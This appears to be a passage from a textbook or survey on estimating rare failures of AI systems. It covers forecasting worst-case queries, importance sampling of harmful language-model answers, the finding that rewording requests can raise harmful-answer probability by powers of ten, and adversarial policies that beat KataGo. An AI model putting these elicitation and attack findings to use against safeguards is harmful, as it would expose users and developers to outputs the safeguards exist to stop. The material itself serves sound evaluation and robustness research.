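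The method assumes that queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Drawing test queries from historical use or a small trial release can make this roughly true, but users find new applications and attackers change their approach. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

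### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat collection, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was about 60 times too low.

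They trace the error to several causes. One is noise in the top few scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten scores. That may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Another is that the true tail may bend away from a straight line, in either direction.

The problem is most serious when the test lacks a whole kind of input. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the common layouts contained none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no layout with traps, while 1,920 layouts in use have a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted to the scores of trap-free layouts can't predict the agent's scores on layouts with traps. The Good–Turing estimate might indicate that some kinds of input are missing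 from the test, but not how badly the system would handle them.

Schwarzer and Niekum correct inaccurate forecasts by training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, their method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In the grid experiment, ordinary training for better performance reduced the error just as much as their method.

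An accurate forecast does not make a model safe. In a run of the password experiment without a safeguard against the model getting worse, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model did get worse. Its highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to test mainly on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then weight the results to undo the bias. This is importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use and $T(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

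$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \sum_x P(x)F(x) = \sum_x T(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{T(x)}\,F(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{T(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

where the $k$ inputs $x_i$ come from the test distribution. The formula is exact on average, provided that $T$ gives some probability to every input that can fail.

Suppose that a risky kind of input makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs in use, and a tester makes it half of a 1,000-input test. The system fails on 20 of the roughly 500 risky inputs and on none of the others. Each failure has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimated failure rate is

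$$\frac{20 \times 0.00002}{1{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million inputs to find one such failure on average.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester can guess where the failures are. A single failure among the ordinary inputs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate 5,000-fold, to 0.002. If such failures exist but are rare, most tests will contain none of them, and the estimated rate will be much too low.

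In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would get the highest logit. To get reference values for these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

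They tried two ways of choosing the test inputs. One raises the frequency of input tokens that tend to increase the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. Their average squared errors correspond to being wrong by roughly these factors:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
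|---|---|---|---|
| The same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Treating positions separately worked best on the smallest model. The random walk did better on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. An estimate that is off by a factor of 5 is useful when the possible values span a factor of 10,000. However, real failures usually involve long answers to natural prompts, and these experiments covered neither.

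### Rare answers to a single query

Importance sampling can also estimate the elicitation probability of a single query by sampling different answers to it. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from altered versions of each model that were more likely to behave harmfully. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

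The estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough with their method for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. At that level, the comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples is noisy, since they contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The judge's errors also limit accuracy, because if it wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could consist entirely of false alarms.

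Estimates that take little compute made it possible to study how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. A low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model handles the request safely.

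To forecast the worst query in a larger set, they measured the share $G(\tau)$ of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is then

$$1 - G(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts were accurate, but the check was fairly easy because the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

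The method needs access to a model's weights. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe one that can work from a model's answers alone. It repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, lets the model write a new ending and decides whether to keep the change. The rule for keeping changes favours answers with an unusual value of some measure $\phi$, so that an answer $y$ appears with probability

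$$P_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,P(y).$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the preference. Dorman and colleagues combined runs at many settings and corrected for the preference in each.

One study estimated how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, its method measured probability densities several powers of ten lower than ordinary sampling could. The estimates for the rarest texts were still changing as the runs got longer, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

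Many of the texts rated hardest were just a syllable repeated dozens of times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so it rates one very long nonsense word as very advanced prose. A search for extreme scores can find flaws in the measure as easily as failures of the model, so someone has to read the results.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling over inputs doesn't work if the tester can't find any input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that code, $2^{-256}$. Activation extrapolation applies similar reasoning to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

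Wu and Hilton's main version splits the activations just before the output into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and treats them as independent. Suppose a failure requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each of which occurs independently in one of every 10,000 inputs. The failure then has a probability of one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain no failures, but it should contain about 6.6 unusual values of each part. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, of which about 43 are failures, so the estimated probability is also about one in 100 million.

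The true probability is higher than this estimate if unusual values of $a$ and $b$ tend to occur together, and lower if they rarely do. The split reduces this problem by making the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. By the measure in the table above, the method was wrong by factors of 7, 9 and 9, worse than importance sampling. More samples helped only up to a point, so the assumption of independence limited its accuracy.

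Some later work uses no samples at all. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that such a method can be more efficient than random sampling, but the result is for simple, wide networks with random, untrained weights.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid pairing the parts and approach the rare event in steps. Let $s$ be the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the model outputs the target when $s \geq 0$. With rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

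$$\Pr[s \geq 0] = \Pr[s \geq L_1] \times \Pr[s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1] \times \dots \times \Pr[s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}].$$

Suppose that the method starts with 1,000 sets of activations and puts the first threshold where 100 of them exceed it. It discards the other 900 and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. It then moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, and sets the next threshold in the same way. If five rounds each keep 10% and 40% of the final group reach zero, the estimate is

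$$0.1^5 \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Each step involves a common event, so a modest number of activations can lead to a very small probability.

The random moves have to follow the distribution of activations that real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu approximate this distribution with a formula fitted to a sample, and any mismatch biases the result. Some activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

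### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a decision about which mistakes are worse. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton's main measure is the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The error measure depends only on the ratio of the estimated failure probability to the true one, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in a thousand as at one in a billion. It penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

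This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating an unknown risk would not have true probabilities to fit such a formula to.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that allows zeros:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

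The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss:

| Loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| New loss, $\alpha = 2$ | 6.7 | 1.4 | Finite |
| New loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | Finite |

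The loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so a method can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. But the penalty for estimating zero is still large. With the paper's $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, it is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion event and 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 event.

The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method looked best on Wu and Hilton's three models. With $\alpha = 1.5$, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, the pairing method beat splitting because the pairing method tends to overestimate, which this loss penalises only lightly. Importance sampling, the best approach in Wu and Hilton's comparison, often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the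 pairing method's bias, but estimates that err equally in both directions would be more useful for deciding which of many possible faults to investigate first.

The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%, still much smaller than the methods' typical error. The larger uncertainty is whether the ranking of the methods would hold for modern language models, since the largest model in these comparisons had four layers.

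## Rare cases chosen by an adversary and rare cases drawn at random

Take again the classifier that gets 2% of a common class and 40% of a rare class wrong. Its overall error is 2.38% as long as the rare class makes up 1% of inputs and nobody chooses inputs with its mistakes in mind. How far an adversary can raise the error depends on what the adversary controls:

| Who or what determines the inputs | Error |
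|---|---|
| Chance, in the usual mix | 2.38% |
| An adversary who sets only the mix of categories | 40% |
| An adversary who picks individual natural inputs | 100% |
| An adversary who alters inputs | Up to 100%, even if the classifier gets every natural input right |

An adversary who controls only the proportion of each class can send nothing but rare-class inputs, but can't choose which ones, so the error rate can't exceed 40%. If the adversary can pick individual inputs, they need only one that fails, and about one in 42 random inputs does.

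An adversary can also repeat a failure at will. Finding a fault that affects one input in a million takes a million random tries on average, or about 28 hours at ten tries a second. After that, every input can be a failure until the developer fixes the fault. The rarity of a fault therefore determines how much the search costs, but not how many failures follow. (If a language model samples its answers, a query may not work every time, but one with an elicitation probability of 1% still works once in 100 tries on average.)

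### The worst mix of categories

The mix of classes can change without anyone intending harm, as when a driverless car moves to a city with more pedestrians. If the inputs within each class stay the same, the overall error is the average of the class errors, weighted by each class's share. When the rare class makes up 10% of inputs, the classifier above has an error of $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$. At 50%, the error rises to 21%, the classifier's class-balanced error.

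A developer who doesn't know the future mix can train for the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\,L_y(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi(y)$ for the share of class $y$ in the mix, and $L_y(\theta)$ for the average loss on that class. The sum is a weighted average, so it is largest when the mix contains only the class with the highest loss.

In the earlier example of two overlapping clouds of points, the rule with the best class-balanced accuracy is protected against any change in the mix of classes, because it has the same error on both. But in the original mix, its error is more than three times the lowest possible.

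With many classes, some are much harder than others even when all are equally common. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, report that a standard network had an average error of about 24% on ImageNet but about 80% on some classes. Planning for test data made up entirely of the worst class would be too pessimistic for most uses, so they limited how far the class proportions could move from those in the training data.

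Their training method alternates between two steps. First, the network learns from a batch of pictures, with each picture's loss weighted by its class's share of the current mix divided by that class's share of the training data. A simulated adversary then raises the shares of the classes with the highest losses, and the method pulls the mix back if it has passed the limit.

Under the most extreme mixes, this lowered the error by about 8 points on the training pictures but only about 2.5 points on new ones. The network had probably learned the particular training pictures of the hard classes better than the classes themselves. The 2.5-point gain is also small compared with the gap between 24% and 80%. Finding the worst mix in advance and training on it throughout worked less well and made the network significantly worse on the easy classes.

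Most changes of mix don't seek out a classifier's weaknesses. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, treat a change as the sum of many small random ones. Their model divides the original distribution into $m$ equally probable pieces, multiplies the probability of each by a random positive weight $W$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For large $m$, the average of any quantity $\varphi$ then changes by a roughly normal amount with mean zero and standard deviation

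$$\frac{\text{sd}(W)}{\mathbb{E}[W]} \times \frac{\text{sd}(\varphi)}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

In the two-class example, let $\varphi$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.152. With 10,000 pieces, and random weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, the error rate has a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points and would usually stay between 2.1% and 2.7%, because most of the random changes cancel out. An adversary who could reweight the same pieces would put all the weight on those that contain errors.

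Jeong and Rothenhäusler found patterns that fit their random model in gene activity data from 44 human tissues, and they argue that planning for the worst case may be too conservative in many applications. Their argument is reasonable when nobody gains from a failure and the changes are small and numerous. But a robotaxi fleet that moves to a city full of roadworks faces one large change, and the random model would badly underestimate its effect.

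### Tests built from one model's mistakes

Researchers sometimes act as the adversary themselves. When the best models all score near the top of a test, researchers can make it harder by keeping only the examples that a particular model gets wrong. This is unfair to the model used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and have 40 of their 100 mistakes in common. On the 100 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On the 100 that B gets wrong, the scores are reversed, so the ranking depends only on which model was used for filtering.

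Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a milder form of this with 18 language models and four datasets. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few such examples remain. The model itself may still get some of the remaining examples right.

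In MNLI, one of the datasets, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when they were used as the filter themselves, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. This may be partly noise, because a few answers can change a model's rank when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

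Filtering also tends to keep questions with doubtful answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and the stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed about the examples that remained. A strong model may get an example "wrong" because the recorded label is questionable, so a filtered test partly measures how well models predict questionable labels.

Similar problems can arise when people write the examples. For the ANLI dataset, writers tried to fool a particular model, which in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-large. On the examples from those rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. A model that simply lacked the ability would score at chance, so the lower score must come partly from how the writers chose the examples. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a test's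 difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

A model's score on a filtered test doesn't determine its failure rate on the full set. If the filter kept 10% of the examples and the model fails on 60% of those, its failure rate on the full set could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how often it fails on the examples the filter removed.

### Failures that many models share

An adversary who finds a natural input that fools one model may be able to use it against others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on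 them, and the study counts choosing one of these as a high-risk error.

Without any reference material, the models were right 73.5% of the time on average and made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time. But on 15 of the questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 did, and the remaining model was wrong too. These 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for about 46% of all the high-risk errors. If the models had made such errors independently at the average rate, the chance of more than half of them making one on a given question would have been about one in 100 million.

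Shared failures make voting less useful. If three models were each wrong on 20% of questions independently, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models, and on average all three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. One group consisted of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. When it also received passages from a radiology website, its majority answer was wrong on 13% of questions. On 9% of questions, all three members gave the same wrong answer, which would mislead a doctor who took agreement as a sign of safety.

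Confidence also did little to distinguish high-risk errors from correct answers. Measured by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, it averaged 87.8% for high-risk errors and 94.9% for correct answers.

Adding a short explanation by a clinician reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is the most that good reference material could achieve. Nobody chose the questions to make the models fail. For patients who arrive by chance, the clustering leaves the average error rate unchanged but concentrates the harm on people with particular conditions. It also helps anyone looking for failures, because a question that one model gets wrong is a good one to try on another. A question that every model gets wrong may have a disputed answer, as in the filtered language tests, so it is worth checking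 the worst few before counting them as failures.

### Training on examples that fool a model

Examples chosen because a model gets them wrong make an unfair test, but they can be good training data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) paid people to write statements about ten passages, and trained models to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without a model to fool. A second group earned a bonus for fooling a fixed model, and a third for fooling a model that learned from each round's examples before the next round began. Each group wrote 11,000 statements over 20 rounds.

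The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model. After four rounds, the ordinary examples gave the best results. After 20, the model trained on the third group's examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, even though it had fewer usable examples (6,911 against 7,684). The writers had to keep finding new kinds of mistake as the model improved, and their statements were more varied in vocabulary and grammar.

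Adversarial examples can therefore help with inputs that nobody chose to be difficult, but only after enough rounds to cover many kinds of mistake. The experiment used the same ten passages in training and testing, so it doesn't show how many rounds a model would need for text in general.

### Random noise and adversarial noise

An adversary who can alter inputs has far more inputs to choose from. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of $d = 150{,}528$ numbers, so it is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Altering the picture moves the point, and the classifier's answer changes when the point crosses a boundary between classes.

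For a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, the boundary is flat. Let $r$ be the distance from the picture to the boundary. An adversary moves the point straight towards the boundary, so a change of length $r$ is enough. Random noise of length $L$ points mostly in irrelevant directions, and only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of it points towards or away from the boundary. To change the answer, random noise therefore needs a length of roughly

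$$L \approx \sqrt{d} \times r.$$

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this for linear classifiers. For the picture above, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each number by 1/388, or 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than one step on the 256-level scale that most picture files use. A classifier can therefore cope well with visible random noise and still fail after a change that nobody would notice.

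Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to boundaries that are curved but nearly flat. For the result to hold for random noise, a ball with a radius of at least $5dr$ must fit against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The predicted lengths were very accurate for the trained networks they tested, which suggests that the networks' boundaries are fairly flat near ordinary pictures.

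They also considered an adversary who can move the picture only in $m$ randomly chosen directions. The change must then have a length of about $\sqrt{d/m} \times r$. With 1% of the directions, this is only about ten times the shortest possible length, so even an adversary with little control over the picture does far better than chance.

### From errors in noise to adversarial errors

The failure rate in random noise can also be used to predict how close the nearest adversarial error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in a picture. If the boundary is flat, the classifier's errors fill the half of the space beyond it, and only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. That part has a standard deviation of $\sigma$,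 however many dimensions there are. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the distance to the nearest error must be

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or $388\sigma$ for a 224 × 224 colour picture:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | As a share of the noise's typical length |
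|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | $3.09\sigma$ | 0.80% |
| One in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | 1.22% |
| One in a billion | $6.00\sigma$ | 1.55% |

A classifier that correctly labels 99% of the noisy copies of an input still makes an error at a point about 167 times closer to that input than a typical noisy copy. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. By the rule of three, confirming the lower rate would require testing three million noisy copies without a failure.

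Real networks come close to this formula. For pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of a picture's noisy copies, then searched for the smallest change to the picture that caused an error. For most pictures, the size of that change was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made a network label 0.1% of the copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

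For boundaries of any shape, a theorem shows that if a classifier mislabels a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary puts the errors as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem limits this distance for the noisy copies but not for the original picture. In principle, a classifier could make errors only outside a huge ball around the original, with 1% of the copies falling outside, and the nearest error to the original would then be about $390\sigma$ away. Measurements show that trained networks don't behave like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

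In adversarial training for images, the developer generates altered pictures during training and teaches the network their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate. Training on noisy pictures also increased both, with a larger effect on noise tolerance and a smaller one on distance. Because the two are linked, developers can check a defence by measuring accuracy in random noise. Some defences only disrupt the method that searches for errors and leave the errors in place. Accuracy in noise doesn't depend on that search, and Ford and colleagues found that it distinguished such defences from ones that work.

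### When ordinary tests show no errors

A low error rate in random noise doesn't rule out a nearby adversarial error. If a classifier were wrong in one tiny region next to a picture, random noise would almost never land there, but an adversary could still find it. The half-space formula gives the right distance to the nearest error only if the errors are arranged like those beyond a flat boundary.

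Adversarial errors can also exist when a classifier makes no mistakes on natural inputs. In a 2015 example from Fawzi and colleagues, each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical pictures and darker by $a$ in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that only adds up the brightness gets every picture right. But a change of length $\sqrt{d} \times a$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, is enough to make it misclassify a picture, and this length can be made as small as one likes by reducing $a$. For pictures of 5 × 5 pixels with $a = 0.02$, the length is 0.1, whereas turning a vertical picture into a horizontal one takes a change of about 2.8.

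Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends earlier work showing that on some problems every classifier makes errors under attack. Suppose that two classes of pictures are equally common and never overlap, so perfect accuracy is possible without an attack, and that half of the pictures in each class can be paired with pictures of the other class no more than $2\varepsilon$ away. An adversary who can move any picture by up to $\varepsilon$ can move both members of a pair to the point halfway between them. The classifier must give that point a single label, so it gets one of the two wrong. Its error under attack is therefore at least 25%, even if it labels every unaltered picture correctly.

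These examples show that a classifier can have adversarial errors without making errors on natural inputs. They are weaker evidence against a link between adversarial errors and errors on noisy inputs. In the example with lines, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make the classifier wrong about 16% of the time, as the formula for a flat boundary predicts. Testing with noise would therefore reveal a problem that an ordinary test would miss.

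### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The best programs learn by playing against themselves and play far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat one of these programs, KataGo. The adversaries could see how KataGo would respond in any position but could not see its weights, and they could make only legal moves.

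The first adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a second adversary learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured. This adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play above human level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

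Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they don't win by being good at Go. KataGo is strong against ordinary opponents, but that is little evidence of how well it plays in positions those opponents never create. Human experts learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

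Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was adversarial training on hand-written positions. KataGo's developer had set a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions based on the ring attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks these programs shared.

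The first two defences worked well against the adversaries that the programs had trained against. The researchers then trained new ones:

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing power, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | Variant of the ring | 92% | 8% |
| Hand-written positions | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | Variant of the ring | 90% | 26% |
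| Nine rounds | Another variant, from a fresh start | 81% | Under 5% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

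The defences did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched much more, at 65,536 positions per move, the win rate of the final adversary from the nine rounds fell to 42%. A variant of the ring attack still won 56% of games at that level against a KataGo version from May 2024, which had trained on hand-written positions for longer. But most of the new attacks differed from the old ones only in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People who understand the attack can defend against all of these versions about equally well. KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings but not against ring attacks in general, so this was also a failure to generalise to new examples of a known type.

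### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs from ordinary use | The failure rate in that use, within the limits of the sample size | How easily someone could find a failure |
| A separate score for each category | The error in any mix, if inputs within each category stay the same | Whether failures cluster in one part of a category |
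| Examples picked for one model's mistakes | Which weaknesses exist, and which other models share them | The failure rate, and how that model compares with others |
| Random noise | How far noisy inputs can be from an error, at most | Whether there are much closer errors |
| An attack by a newly trained adversary | That a failure exists, and what it cost to find | If the attack fails, whether a stronger one would succeed |

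Only per-category scores directly connect the risk from random inputs with the risk from an adversary, because they can be used to calculate the error for both the usual mix of categories and the worst mix. A failure rate measured on random inputs is not enough to assess the risk from adversaries who pick or alter inputs. Forecasts from random samples have the same limit, because an attacker's queries come from a different distribution.

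A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but even a hundred unsuccessful attacks may only mean that the attackers gave up too soon. A report of an unsuccessful attack is therefore much more useful if it includes the amount of computing power the attackers used and whether they trained against the defended system. For example, KataGo's defences would have passed a test that used only the original adversary.

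Attacks can't replace tests on randomly drawn cases either. KataGo's losses to the ring attack don't show how often it would lose to ordinary players. Similarly, a robotaxi that someone can trick into stopping may still be safer than a human driver on an ordinary day.
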